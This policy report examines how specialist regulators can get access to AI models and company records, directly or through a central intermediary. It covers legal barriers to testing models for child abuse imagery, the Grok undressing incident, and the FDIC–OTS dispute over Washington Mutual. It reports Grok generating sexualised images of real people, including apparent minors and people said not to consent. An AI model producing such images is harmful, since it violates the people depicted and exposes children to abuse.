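The UK Home Office's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* (November 2025) says companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they test whether their models can produce child sexual abuse material. As a result, they cannot tell when their safeguards fail or whether a repair has worked. Developers may also be at risk if they leave a model untested. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) warns that developers, researchers and company representatives can face legal risk for providing a model if users make abuse material with it.

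A general AI regulator faces much the same legal problem, because the criminal law also applies to its staff unless they are exempt. In the biological case, a safety institute could lawfully run the first conversation and send the transcript to a specialist. Here, it may be unlawful for the institute to run the test or for the specialist to receive the results.

Specialists can assess whether a model could produce child sexual abuse material, without making anything illegal, by testing the abilities it would need separately. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, reasons that a model able to draw a child and a nude adult can combine the two. This method is less reliable for showing that a model is safe. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reports that a team including Elissa Redmiles of Georgetown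 University filtered about 94% of the training data for a concept, such as images of children, out of a model. In preliminary results, the model could still produce a child wearing glasses.

Known abuse images are easier to deal with. British border officers can scan a phone against a police database in about 15 seconds, according to the UK Government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The officer gets an alert if there is a match and never has to see the picture. A similar check could find known images in a training set. It would be of little use on a model's output, since a newly generated image won't be in the database.

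The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and works to have it removed, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. In *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules*, the charity classed 56% of illegal AI material in the most severe legal category, up from 41% a year earlier.

### The UK's authorised testers

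Britain allows ministers to license people to run the test. Under section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the Secretary of State can make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to a list of offences. Testers may investigate whether someone has built or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, and whether a technology can create it. The list covers making and possessing indecent images of children, as well as offences involving extreme pornography, intimate images of adults made without consent, and written guidance on abusing children. A tester could therefore examine a chatbot's text as well as an image generator's pictures.

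The Act does not say who should be authorised. The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, which announced the scheme, named AI developers and charities such as the IWF. The Home Office memorandum adds that ministers may authorise people inside government departments, so they could include AISI, which is part of the technology department. The Act gives the communications regulator Ofcom and the intelligence agencies defences to a new offence of possessing a tool made or adapted to generate child abuse images, but it gives AISI no exemption of its own.

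Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, and can vary, suspend or withdraw it. The regulations may require testers to pay fees and make it an offence, punishable by a fine, to break the conditions. Parliament must approve the regulations but has no role in deciding who gets an authorisation. The government also planned an expert group to work out the practical safeguards. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025) lists the group's tasks as protecting sensitive data, preventing illegal images from leaking and supporting researchers who may find the work distressing.

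Sections 111 and 112, which set up the scheme, came into force on 29 June 2026, but they only give ministers the power to make regulations. A charity that started testing relying on the Act alone would face the same legal risk as before, because the defence depends on those regulations and then on an authorisation in the tester's name. The separate offence of possessing an image generator was still not in force in August 2026.

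That offence has another defence, for acts done to prevent or investigate crime, which a well-meaning tester might hope to use. But the tester would have to prove it after being charged, so an advance authorisation is much more useful to an organisation that has to persuade its staff, insurers and lawyers.

The scheme does not require anyone to test. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners wanted the government to do more. In February 2026, the minister answered a parliamentary question about compulsory testing by pointing to the existing criminal law, the Online Safety Act and the bill (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

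Authorisation does not give a tester any right to a model. An authorised charity could try the public version of a chatbot or download an open model, but it would need the developer's agreement to test an unreleased model or switch off its filters. For those tests, the charity needs permission from both a minister and the company, and either can stop it. The minister controls whether the test is lawful, but the specialist still does the examining.

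### The same test in the United States

US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly possess child sexual abuse material, even if the child depicted does not exist. Orrick's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2024) explains that the ban includes computer-made images indistinguishable from a real child, and that a separate rule covers obscene drawings and cartoons.

Mithani found in September 2025 that no federal law protected companies or researchers who test models for this. Arkansas had exempted such testing from its state law, but neither that exemption nor a British authorisation would be a defence to a federal charge. If a tester in Cambridge got an illegal image from a model running in Virginia, the developer could be left storing it on an American server.

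The only body with federal authority to handle child sexual abuse material was the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a nonprofit that receives reports of it. Thorn's engineers told Mithani that when one of their models performs badly, they have to wait for comments from partners who are legally allowed to store and review the images, which slows each round of improvement. One engineer said Thorn would do more testing itself if it knew which parts were legally risky.

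Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, has proposed that Congress pass a narrow safe harbour, a law protecting people who test in good faith. The Justice Department could instead promise not to prosecute them, much as it did for security researchers in 2022, but a later administration could withdraw the promise. Companies could also make private agreements with the department, though Pfefferkorn doubts this would work for more than a few.

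One objection is that offenders would pose as testers. Pfefferkorn suggests protecting only a company's employees and contractors. That would make the law harder to abuse, but a specialist overseer would need a contract with the company it was examining. A scheme like Britain's, in which the government chooses the testers, would better suit an overseer that wants to test without the company's permission.

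In August 2026, a federal appeals court changed the law slightly. It upheld the dismissal of a charge against a man for possessing obscene AI-generated images of children at home, as LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) summarises. PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* notes that the decision concerns images that do not depict a particular child. The decision offers little protection to a company that makes such images in an office and stores them on its servers. In a case from Ohio, another federal court refused to dismiss charges over AI-generated material, and the jury convicted the defendant, according to the US Department of Justice's *Repeat Sex Offender Convicted of Child Exploitation Offenses*.

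Two bills in Congress address related problems. One, announced in Senator Cornyn's *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), would encourage developers to screen their training data for known abuse images. The other, described in BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025), would protect cloud companies that store abuse material for the police. Neither bill is aimed at testing what a model can generate.

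### Who could investigate Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

X and xAI belonged to the same group, but not all the authorities that investigated the images in early 2026 had power over both.

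| Authority | Company | What it could demand |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, under the UK's Online Safety Act | X | Documents and data, and tests or demonstrations of X's systems |
| Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data-protection authority | X's Irish company and xAI | An account of how they used people's personal data and what safeguards they had |
| European Commission, under the Digital Services Act | X | Risk assessments, explanations and internal documents, which it had ordered X to keep until the end of 2026 |
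| California's attorney general | xAI | Documents and testimony, by subpoena |
| Paris prosecutors, who extended an investigation of X that they had opened in January 2025 | X | Evidence seized in a search, which they carried out at X's French offices |

Ofcom could investigate X over the images that appeared on the network, but it said in February that it could not investigate how the separate Grok service created illegal images, because of the way the Online Safety Act treats chatbots. The data-protection authority could also pursue xAI, but only on questions about personal data. A child-safety specialist who wanted a full account would have needed help from both authorities, or from one in California.

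For much of that story, documents were more useful than the model. They could show what tests the companies had run before launching the feature, what warnings they had received, and when they changed the safeguards. An investigator who tested the chatbot in February would have been using a version that xAI had altered since the scandal began.

A fresh test could still show whether the changes had worked. In early February, Reuters reported that nine of its journalists had tried Grok on pictures of themselves and their colleagues, and that it had produced sexualised images in response to 45 of the first 55 prompts, sometimes after they told it that the person did not consent. The journalists could run this test because adults can volunteer for it, but children cannot consent, so nobody could lawfully repeat it for images of children without special legal protection.

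Such protection would not by itself get a company to test its models. A commentator writing in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* agrees with Pfefferkorn that the law should change but doubts that xAI has much interest in making its model safer.

Britain and the EU have since added rules aimed at the tools themselves. Since 29 June 2026 it has been an offence in Britain to make or supply a generator of fake intimate images of adults. Anyone who took all reasonable steps to prevent its use without consent has a defence, and a company relying on that defence would want test results to show a court. The EU's Digital Omnibus bans AI systems that generate such images of identifiable people without their consent, or that generate child abuse material. The ban also covers systems not designed for this purpose if the output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible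 outcome" and the safeguards are inadequate.

Someone may have to reproduce an outcome to prove that it is reproducible. An authority could do this for images of adults with the help of volunteers, as Reuters did. For child abuse material, the EU rule makes an exception only where national law provides a defence, so the criminal law of the country where a market surveillance authority or its chosen specialist works will determine whether it can run the test.

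## What does a central intermediary add, and how can it delay or distort information?

Five authorities made separate inquiries into Grok's sexualised images, and the two British ones could each investigate only part of the case. A single AI regulator with power over both X and xAI could have asked once for the companies' test records and shared them with specialists in child safety and data protection. But if that regulator had asked for the wrong information, none of the specialists would have received what they needed.

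### The case for one channel

Each additional overseer that holds a developer's secrets increases the risk of a leak. Charnock and colleagues point out that details of a model's safety filters could help attackers bypass them, and that evaluators who work with several companies may unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. A single institute with vetted staff and a secure building is easier to guard than a dozen agencies, some of which have no experience protecting secrets that foreign governments want.

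The usual reply to the worry about leaks is that specialists can examine material without taking it away. Besides the secure rooms that Casper and colleagues proposed, Charnock and colleagues list safeguards from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically and logs of every file an auditor opens. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) agrees that secure infrastructure can allow meaningful outside scrutiny with little loss of security, but notes that what is in place falls short of what is possible. Secure rooms therefore address the worry only where they have been built. A central body can also leak, and a single breach there could expose the secrets of every developer it deals with.

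Regulators also struggle to recruit technical staff because private companies pay more, as von Knebel notes in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*. A central institute has enough work to keep a machine-learning engineer busy, unlike an equality body that tests two hiring tools a year. The institute can also reuse what it builds, as AISI can with its cyber ranges.

In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues suggest that safety institutes could contract outside experts to help develop tests. This would bring in specialist knowledge and still allow the use of classified information, though coordinating the work would take time and money. They also warn against exaggerating the need for security clearances. Much of the work on biological tests, such as testing how well a model troubleshoots laboratory methods, doesn't require a clearance. Specialists can also share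 an institute's engineers without letting the institute decide which questions they ask.

A central body may also get more access from developers. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), developers' control over outside testing includes who does it and who pays. A small nonprofit that dislikes the terms can do little except decline to test, while a government institute acting for several agencies is harder for developers to refuse. Brundage and colleagues cite the pre-release tests by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, as examples of deeper access. But they also cite pilots with METR and Apollo Research, both nonprofits, so deeper access doesn't require government backing. An institute's bargaining power also helps a specialist only if the institute is willing to use it for the specialist's question.

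Developers reasonably complain about duplicate requests. Outside access takes up their employees' time, and ten agencies could easily ask for the same account of a model's training data in ten formats. Charnock and colleagues recommend a single liaison at the company and common standards, which leave less to negotiate each time. A shared request form could reduce duplication further, because the company would answer the standard questions once for all agencies, and each agency would add its own. Some duplication is still worth keeping, because it can reveal when a company gives two agencies different answers to the same question.

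A single tester can also produce more consistent findings. If one agency tests a model with its filters on and another tests a different version with them off, their results may appear to conflict even though both are correct. A central institute can set the same version and settings for everyone. Separate agencies could get much of this benefit by agreeing on a standard way to report their test conditions, and they would be less likely to all make the same mistake.

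A central intermediary can see risks that span specialties, and this advantage is the hardest to get any other way. For example, a model might be able to plan laboratory work and also break into the computers that a DNA manufacturer uses to screen its orders. The cyber agency would see one more company that hackers could attack. The biosecurity agency would be fairly unconcerned about the model's laboratory skills because it trusts the manufacturer to stop dangerous orders. Only someone with both results could see that the model's hacking ability removes the safeguard the biosecurity agency relies on. Specialists with direct access could send their findings to a central body afterwards, if the law let them share the material. The central body would then see the combined risk without having to approve each test.

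### What nine other industries do

In many industries, governments have had to decide how much testing to do themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, eight American and one from the EU. The regimes cover civil aircraft, radio devices, medical software, companies' annual reports, financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, in the power grid and at government contractors.

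Stein and colleagues divided each audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. They found that public bodies generally did more of this work where a few companies dominated the industry and where audits were "critical", meaning that outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risks are uncertain, the company's claims are costly to verify and the information is sensitive. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved at all three stages. Radio devices are too numerous and varied for a public body to test them all, so private auditors collect and judge the evidence while the public body oversees the auditors.

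From this pattern, they recommend that a public body take a direct part in testing an AI model when three conditions hold:

- The test concerns a critical risk, such as one to national security.
- It needs grey-box or white-box access.
- It involves sensitive information.

They think private auditors under public oversight could handle most audits of a company's governance and security, along with standard black-box tests.

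The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Stein and colleagues ranked nine cases using rough proxies, such as the number of Google News results as a measure of public concern about an industry. They acknowledge that they did not measure how well each regime worked. Governments may audit aircraft closely because audits prevent crashes, or because voters expect audits after a crash.

The condition about access also fits some AI tests badly. Questioning a helpful-only model counts as just black-box access on Charnock and colleagues' scale, but the answers may be among the most sensitive any test produces.

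Stein and colleagues were comparing public auditors with private ones, so their recommendation, even if right, doesn't settle whether a specialist should go through a central body. The US nuclear weapons agency and Britain's NCSC are both specialists and public bodies, and they could meet the conditions without an intermediary. The argument is stronger against a private specialist working alone. But Stein and colleagues also accept experts appointed by a public body, so a nonprofit such as SecureBio could still do the examining.

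Their reasoning weighs against using a central tester for hiring tools. Many employers may use such tools, and checking one rarely involves national secrets, so the work is more like auditing radio devices than aircraft. A central institute that insisted on testing every employer's system would soon fall behind.

A central intermediary might also fall behind on the most advanced models. Stein and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a public body overseeing an AI industry the size of America's would need hundreds of auditing staff. Gathering evidence on a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors.

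### How a relay can fail

Suppose the equality body in the hiring example can't approach the employer or the vendor directly and has to ask the market surveillance authority to do so. The authority may set a threshold for acting, such as evidence of discrimination. But the equality body wants the records because it doesn't have that evidence yet. America's deposit insurer faced a similar threshold at Washington Mutual, a bank that failed in 2008. A better rule would require the specialist to show only that the request falls within its mandate.

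Once the authority accepts the request, it goes into a queue. An official with a faulty medical device to deal with may reasonably leave a complaint about job applications until later. A deadline would help, but without extra staff, the authority may meet it by sending a less detailed answer.

Rewording is harder to spot. For example, the equality body might ask how often the tool rejected suitable women compared with suitable men, and an official who doesn't specialise in discrimination might reword this to ask whether the tool is equally accurate for men and women. The vendor in the earlier worked example could truthfully say yes, and the authority would close the file without learning how many suitable women the tool had rejected. The authority could avoid this by forwarding the question word for word or letting the equality body approve any changes.

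Redaction can cause similar problems. The vendor might ask the authority to redact the score applicants needed for an interview, claiming it is a trade secret. The authority doesn't need that number, so it agrees. The equality body then can't work out whether a slightly lower cut-off would have narrowed the gap. Charnock and colleagues suggest redacting sensitive details that are not central to the results, which is sensible as long as whoever does the redacting knows which details are central. The specialist could read the full version in a secure room and then argue for keeping the parts it needs.

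The authority might also send a summary instead of the data. Even a very short summary can be useful to someone who has other evidence. For example, OpenAI once attested that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, which was useful to METR because it had already run its own tests. An equality body that has tested nothing has no findings to compare with such a statement, so it needs the underlying records, or at least a sample of them.

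The two bodies may also want different things. Once the vendor has corrected the tool, the authority may regard its job as done, while the equality body still has a complainant whom the old version rejected. A safety institute that relies on a developer's goodwill for its next pre-release test has a reason not to press it too hard on another body's behalf. A right to approach the company directly after a refusal or a missed deadline would protect the specialist, but companies would lose some of the convenience of dealing with one body.

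Companies can also exploit a single channel. Von Knebel describes "information capture", in which companies overwhelm a regulator with complex material or show it only the evidence they have selected. If every specialist depends on the same regulator, a company can mislead all of them by misleading that regulator.

In joint tests by national safety institutes, one institute can write tasks that another runs. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined three such exercises from 2024 and 2025, and in each the institutes that led the exercise also ran the models. In the July 2025 test of AI agents, led by Singapore and the UK, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. According to the published records, the lead ran those tasks, and its tools also scored the results.

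The automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff were well placed to notice mistakes in Kiswahili, but they did not control the scoring tool. Their lack of control may have had nothing to do with the mistakes, since an automated scorer can be bad at Kiswahili whoever operates it. Adan and colleagues say that the records can't establish a cause or show whether Kenya chose its role. Like Kenya, Canada had no documented model runs in any of the three exercises. They recommend checking automated scorers separately in each language, giving every participant direct access to the models, and letting each participant lead part of the test. Checking the scorers in each language would be worth doing even if one institute continued to run everything.

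### Illustration: a delay of 90 days

Suppose a biosecurity specialist has three questions about a new model, and each depends on the answer to the one before. If every round takes 30 days through the intermediary, she waits 90 days for the last answer. The 30 days is an assumption, although the amended AI Act sets a 30-day limit for some requests that rights bodies make through another authority.

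Google released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026, announcing the first on 30 September (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026) and the fourth on 18 November (Kavukcuoglu, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). A specialist who sent her first question about Argon on 30 September would have had her answers on 30 October, 29 November and 29 December. By the second answer, Google had released three newer models.

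How much this matters depends partly on how different the newer models are. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) scored Neon only one point above its predecessor, Gemini 4 Carbon, on a general index of ability. Findings about what one model can do might therefore roughly hold for the next. Findings about a safety filter are less likely to carry over, because a developer can change a filter without changing the model's general ability.

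If the company would take ten days to answer each question even with direct access, the intermediary adds 60 of the 90 days. The specialist could also save time by sending all her questions at once, but only if she already knew what they were. An equality body asking for last year's hiring records can usually do that. A new model also can't change the decisions it is asking about, though it may lose evidence if the employer deletes the records while it waits.

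An intermediary's own backlog can delay information even if it communicates quickly with the specialist body. Google released four models in seven weeks, or 35 working days. An institute that gave each model the EU code's 20 working days would need 80. Testing one model at a time, it could have got no further than the second by the day Google released the fourth, and Google is only one developer. Unless the institute ran several tests in parallel or carried out shorter checks on minor updates, specialists would have to wait longer with each release.

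### Illustration: how much gets lost

In the second illustration, which is about documents, the intermediary passes on a share *p* of the relevant items, and a specialist working alone has time to read a share *c* of them. Other things equal, using the intermediary works better when *p* is greater than *c*.

Suppose a company holds 1,000 documents, 100 of which are relevant, and the specialist has time to read 300. If she picks them at random, she can expect to find 30 relevant ones, so *c* is 0.3. An intermediary with more staff reads all 1,000 and passes on 60 of the relevant ones and nothing else, so *p* is 0.6. The specialist sees twice as many relevant documents through the intermediary, even though it missed 40.

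She probably wouldn't read at random. If she knew which teams to ask about and which terms to search for, she might find 80 of the 100 in the same time, and direct access would be better. Good indexes and search tools also raise *c*, while a company can lower it by handing over disorganised material.

The intermediary's share rises if it has more staff, a clearer idea of what the specialist is looking for, or stronger legal powers that let it obtain documents the company would have withheld from the specialist. Rewording, redaction and a reluctance to upset the company reduce that share.

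The model treats all relevant documents as equally important, but they seldom are. One of the 100 might be an engineer's note that the AI system filled in a step missing from a published laboratory method. A biologist would see at once why that mattered, but a generalist might take it for routine praise. A biologist reading at random has a 30% chance of finding the note. An intermediary that passes on 60% of the relevant documents might still leave out every note like this one, because what it omits depends on what its staff don't understand.

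The comparison also leaves out delay, the chance to ask a follow-up question, and the difference between a document and a summary of it. The specialist could also combine the two approaches by reading the intermediary's 60 documents first and spending the rest of her time on a random sample of the others.

| Route | Documents she reads | Relevant documents she can expect to find |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, reading at random | 300 | 30 |
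| Intermediary only | 60 | 60 |
| Intermediary's selection, then a random sample of the rest | 300 | About 70 |

The sample also lets her check the intermediary's work by estimating *p*, which she couldn't otherwise know. If she finds ten relevant documents among the 240 extra ones she reads, she can estimate that the intermediary missed about 40 of the 100.

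## What happened when a deposit insurer depended on another supervisor for access?

A specialist can check what an intermediary left out only if she has a right to look for herself. The US Congress gave the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) the right to examine any bank whose deposits it insures, including those that another agency supervises. But in 2002 the FDIC signed an agreement that made this right hard to use. It then struggled to examine banks including Washington Mutual (WaMu), whose collapse in September 2008 was the largest US bank failure until then.

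The fullest account is *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010), by the offices of inspector general (OIGs) of the Treasury and the FDIC. An OIG audits a government body from within but independently of its managers. The two offices read both agencies' letters and internal emails, so we know what each agency said privately as well as what it told the other.

### Two agencies and two ratings

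The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), part of the Treasury, was WaMu's main supervisor. It carried out the full examinations and could order the bank to change its practices. The FDIC had the narrower task of assessing how likely the bank was to fail and what a failure would cost the insurance fund. In 2008 the FDIC estimated that liquidating WaMu would cost between $25.3 billion and $57.8 billion. A loss in the middle of that range would have emptied the fund. The FDIC was therefore like a specialist overseer, with the OTS as the central intermediary.

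The two agencies also wanted different things. As the former FDIC chairman William Isaac pointed out at the time, a main supervisor hopes to help a weak bank recover, while an insurer wants to deal with it early, before it loses more of its value. Thorson (2010), in *Statement of the Honorable Eric M. Thorson*, told the Senate that WaMu had supplied as much as 15% of the OTS's revenue. That gave the OTS a financial reason to go easy on the bank, though it doesn't prove that it did.

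Each agency rated the bank on its own scale.

| Main supervisor's rating (CAMELS) | FDIC's rating for large banks (LIDI) |
|---|---|
| 1: sound in every respect | A: low concern about the risk to the fund |
| 2: fundamentally sound | B: ordinary concern |
| 3: some degree of concern | C: more than ordinary concern |
| 4: unsafe and unsound practices | D: high concern |
| 5: extremely unsafe practices | E: serious concern |

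CAMELS stands for the six things examiners assess: capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Rymer (2010), in *The Role of Regulators in Exercising Their Supervision of Washington Mutual Bank*, explains that examiners could consider future risks under these criteria but in practice rated a bank's current condition. The FDIC's own rating was more forward-looking, and the FDIC did not show it to the bank.

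### The 2002 agreement

A back-up examination is an FDIC examination of a bank that another agency supervises. The statute allows one whenever the FDIC's board decides that it needs to know the bank's condition for insurance purposes. The 2002 agreement with the other banking agencies narrowed this to banks that posed a "heightened risk", meaning those that were short of capital or that the main supervisor had rated 3, 4 or 5.

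For a bank rated 1 or 2, the FDIC could ask to join an examination if the bank's deterioration might soon put it in trouble, but the main supervisor had to agree. If the supervisor refused, the FDIC could take the dispute to the heads of the two agencies. The FDIC also promised to rely on the main supervisor's work as far as possible. It could keep one of its own examiners at each of the eight largest banking organisations, including WaMu.

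In its Senate testimony, *Examining the Role of Regulators in the Supervision of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010), the FDIC explained why it had signed the agreement. It said that the other agencies worried about duplicated work and that it made concessions to reach a consensus. It also said the terms had seemed reasonable when banks were highly profitable.

The FDIC wanted to examine a bank to find out whether it was risky, but it first had to show that the bank was risky, and the proof that counted was a poor rating from the main supervisor. If the OTS had rated a bank too generously, the FDIC could not get in to correct the mistake. Both the FDIC and the inspectors general called this requirement circular.

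Suppose a main supervisor oversees 100 banks, ten of which are in serious trouble, and rates only seven of those ten poorly. The insurer can examine those seven without the supervisor's consent. It needs consent to examine the other three, however good its examiners are, because the supervisor has rated them sound. If the insurer could also examine 31 of the remaining 93 banks, chosen at random, it would on average examine one of those three.

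### What the OTS allowed, year by year

Until the end of 2004, the FDIC was the main supervisor of a smaller bank owned by WaMu's parent company, and the OTS routinely used FDIC examiners at WaMu. On 1 January 2005 the parent merged the two banks, and the FDIC lost its role as main supervisor. From then on, it needed back-up access to send anyone to WaMu except its one permanent examiner.

In the same year, WaMu moved from ordinary fixed-rate mortgages towards subprime loans, which go to people with poor credit records, and "option" mortgages, which let borrowers pay less than the monthly interest and add the rest to their debt.

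In 2005 the OTS granted the FDIC's request but did not let it review Long Beach Mortgage, a subprime lender, because it belonged to WaMu's parent company and not to the bank. The FDIC read the statute as extending its authority to a bank's affiliates. In 2006 the parent moved Long Beach into the bank, so the FDIC was then insuring a bank that owned a lender whose loan files it had not been able to read.

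On 1 September 2006 the OTS refused the FDIC's next request. It argued that the FDIC had not disagreed with any of its findings and so had shown no need to take part. The FDIC replied that the agreement did not require it to disagree first. Internal emails show that OTS officials believed a bank had to be rated 3 before the FDIC could join, a condition that Rymer could not find in the agreement. The dispute went to both agencies' headquarters, and on 10 November, 70 days after refusing, the OTS agreed to let the FDIC take part.

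The OTS gave way only in part. The FDIC's permanent examiner could work at the bank while the OTS team was there, but he had to send all information requests through the OTS's lead examiner. The OTS would consider any extra FDIC staff case by case. That autumn the examiner had also lacked basic facilities. According to the FDIC, after WaMu moved headquarters, he went four months without a desk there or access to the electronic library the bank kept for its regulators.

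In 2007, the OTS granted the FDIC access but did not let it read the home loan files. The OTS considered reading them part of examining the bank, which was the OTS's own job, rather than part of assessing insurance risk.

According to Thorson, about half of WaMu's subprime loans and 73% of its option mortgages were "stated income" loans, on which borrowers reported their income without having to prove it. Summary figures could show how many borrowers were keeping up with their payments, but someone had to open the loan files to see whether the incomes were plausible.

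The FDIC also wanted to check whether WaMu was following the new guidance on risky mortgages that the banking agencies had issued in October 2006. It offered to split the files with the OTS. The OTS replied that it was not reviewing them itself until the bank had had time to adapt. The FDIC was therefore supposed to rely on work that the OTS had postponed.

In 2008, the FDIC asked to send nine examiners. The OTS thought that was a lot, but agreed. It again refused the FDIC access to the loan files, and said the FDIC could assess the quality of the bank's loans by reading the OTS's working papers.

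### Who was worried first?

The ratings suggest at first that the FDIC saw the danger years before the OTS.

| Insurance period | OTS rating | FDIC rating |
|---|---|---|
| January 2003 to January 2004 | 2 | B |
| July 2004 to March 2007 | 2 | B/C |
| June to December 2007 | 2 | C |
| March 2008 | 3 | D |
| June 2008 | 3 | E |

The FDIC lowered its rating to B/C in July 2004, more than three and a half years before the OTS changed its own. But this was only half a step down, and the loans that later caused the bank to fail were not the reason for it. The FDIC was concerned at the time about flat earnings and a plan to cut $1 billion in costs. It did not warn about subprime lending and careless checks on borrowers in its quarterly reports until a year later.

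OTS examiners were writing much the same thing. They had been criticising WaMu's checks on borrowers since at least 2003, and in 2005 they told WaMu that market conditions might be hiding greater credit risk. They still rated the bank 2, and Thorson found it "difficult to understand" how they could do so year after year. Judging by their reports, the two agencies seem to have noticed similar problems and differed more in how they acted on them.

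WaMu's insurance premiums also depended on the OTS's rating. FDIC rules based premiums on the main supervisor's rating and the bank's capital, so the FDIC's own lower rating had no effect on them. WaMu stayed in the lowest-risk category until the end of 2007. From March 2007 to June 2008 the FDIC charged WaMu about $215 million, but the bank paid only $51 million because Congress had given long-standing contributors to the fund a credit.

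The agencies clashed openly over the rating in May 2008. The FDIC calculated that WaMu needed another $5 billion in capital to withstand possible losses. The OTS rejected the calculation, partly because it did not follow standard accounting rules, but did not provide one of its own. In July the FDIC told WaMu's directors that it considered the bank a 4. In September the FDIC raised the matter with OTS headquarters, where a senior official replied that the regional offices should finish discussing it first.

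The OTS and the FDIC both lowered WaMu's rating to 4 on 18 September, 133 days after the first recorded sign of disagreement. Depositors were already withdrawing their money, including $16.7 billion in the eight days after Lehman Brothers failed. On 25 September the OTS closed WaMu, and the FDIC arranged its sale to JPMorgan Chase for $1.89 billion.

### Would more access have changed anything?

The record gives only limited support to the idea that the FDIC would have warned about the bank if the OTS had not restricted its access. The FDIC got some form of back-up access every year from 2005 to 2008, but it did not challenge the rating until mid-2008. Before then it thought a rating of 2 was right, because borrowers were still paying and the bank was making money. Its examiners said later that nobody could have predicted how fast house prices would fall.

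This case is not a fair test of full access, because the FDIC never saw the loan files. The files might have persuaded it sooner. But the OTS could read them and had found serious faults in the bank's lending, yet it did not change the rating. FDIC examiners might well have done the same, since they too were judging the bank by its current profits.

The FDIC also had little power to act on problems it found at a bank it didn't supervise. It could take enforcement action, but it first had to recommend action to the main supervisor, wait 60 days, and then win a vote of its own board, which included the director of the OTS. It could skip the wait in an urgent case but still needed the vote. In 2008 FDIC officials briefly considered enforcement action and decided it would be easier to persuade the OTS to change the rating.

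The FDIC was partly responsible for its own dependence. It had agreed to the 2002 terms and written the rules that tied premiums to another agency's rating. In a memo to the board, *Approval of the Interagency Memorandum of Understanding on Special Examinations*, Thompson, Murton and Glassman (2010) note that from 2005 the FDIC's chairman had authority to resolve disputes under the agreement. The ban on reading loan files still lasted two years. The inspectors general and a Senate subcommittee criticised both the FDIC and the OTS for not stepping in more aggressively, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators did little to halt reckless practices at WaMu*.

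The insurance fund lost nothing on WaMu because JPMorgan Chase bought the bank, so no loss to the fund can be attributed to the access rules. The inspectors general made a narrower and stronger argument that the FDIC was responsible for covering a possible loss of about $41.5 billion but could not get the information it needed to estimate it, a problem the sale did not fix.

### IndyMac, where the insurer gave up its own access

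IndyMac, a California mortgage lender that the OTS also supervised, failed on 11 July 2008. By July 2009 the estimated cost to the insurance fund was $10.7 billion. FDIC OIG's *The FDIC’s Role in the Monitoring of IndyMac Bank* (2009) provides the best evidence that an on-site examination can change a bank's rating and that a right of access does little for an agency that stops using it.

FDIC examiners joined the OTS at IndyMac in 2001, 2002 and 2003, and spent more hours there than at any other bank they examined in a back-up role. In 2001 the OTS proposed a rating of 2. The FDIC's team thought the bank deserved a 3, took the disagreement to headquarters, and won. (By the following year, both agencies considered it a 2 again.)

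The OTS wanted the FDIC's specialists at IndyMac. Much of the bank's balance sheet consisted of assets with no market price, which it valued with its own financial models. The specialists could test the assumptions in those models, and the OTS was short of people who could. The specialists said they had to be at the bank to do it.

In 2004 the FDIC's regional director decided that the agency would not take part in the next examination of IndyMac. The FDIC's case manager for the bank and its markets specialist both wanted to continue, and the specialist wrote that the OTS had "requested and begged for our capital markets expertise on site". But IndyMac was rated 2, which under the agreement normally meant no back-up examination, and some at the FDIC worried that it was in effect subsidising OTS examinations. Headquarters never heard about the decision, because regional offices reported only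 the requests they approved.

FDIC officials in the region later said that the agency had lost its "eyes and ears" at the bank. For more than three years, the FDIC relied on OTS reports and its own monitoring from a distance. Five case managers handled IndyMac between 2004 and mid-2007, one of them for only two months. The FDIC did not return until January 2008, when the bank was already losing money heavily.

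In one episode from those last months, the OTS kept important information from the FDIC. At a meeting on 9 May 2008, IndyMac's auditors told the bank and the OTS that its capital at the end of March had been too low for it to count as "well-capitalized". Below that level, the bank would have needed the FDIC's permission to go on taking brokered deposits, which are funds that brokers place with banks paying high interest. The OTS's regional director kept IndyMac above the threshold by letting it count money that its parent paid in during May as if it had arrived by March. FDIC staff did not know about the meeting, so they did not know that the decision on brokered deposits should have come to them. IndyMac went on ordering these deposits until 1 July. FDIC OIG thought that restricting them earlier could have reduced the fund's losses.

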